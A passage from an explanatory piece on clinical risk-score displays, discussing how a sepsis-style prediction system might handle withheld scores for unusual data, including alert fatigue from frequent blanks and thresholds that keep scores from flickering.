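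If the system displayed the score but marked it as unreliable, the line would stay unbroken and the nurse could still follow the trend, which can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. But if the four o'clock score came from a faulty reading, the line could show a rise or fall that never happened.

Frequent blanks would also create work. At COMPOSER's rates, a 30-patient unit would have four to eight blanks at every hourly update. Spending five minutes checking each of those patients would take 20 to 40 minutes of every hour, so staff would soon learn to ignore most blanks.

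Some blanks would occur because a patient's familiarity value hovers around the cutoff, at 4% one hour and 6% the next. Developers could stop the score from repeatedly disappearing and returning by requiring a higher value to restore it than to keep it, though this would make some blanks last longer. They could also save prompts for the most important blanks, such as those that follow a rising score. A nurse who sees "No score at 4 p.m.: unusual data. Last score 9% and rising" has more reason to repeat the vital signs than one who sees a blank after a day of steady 2% scores.
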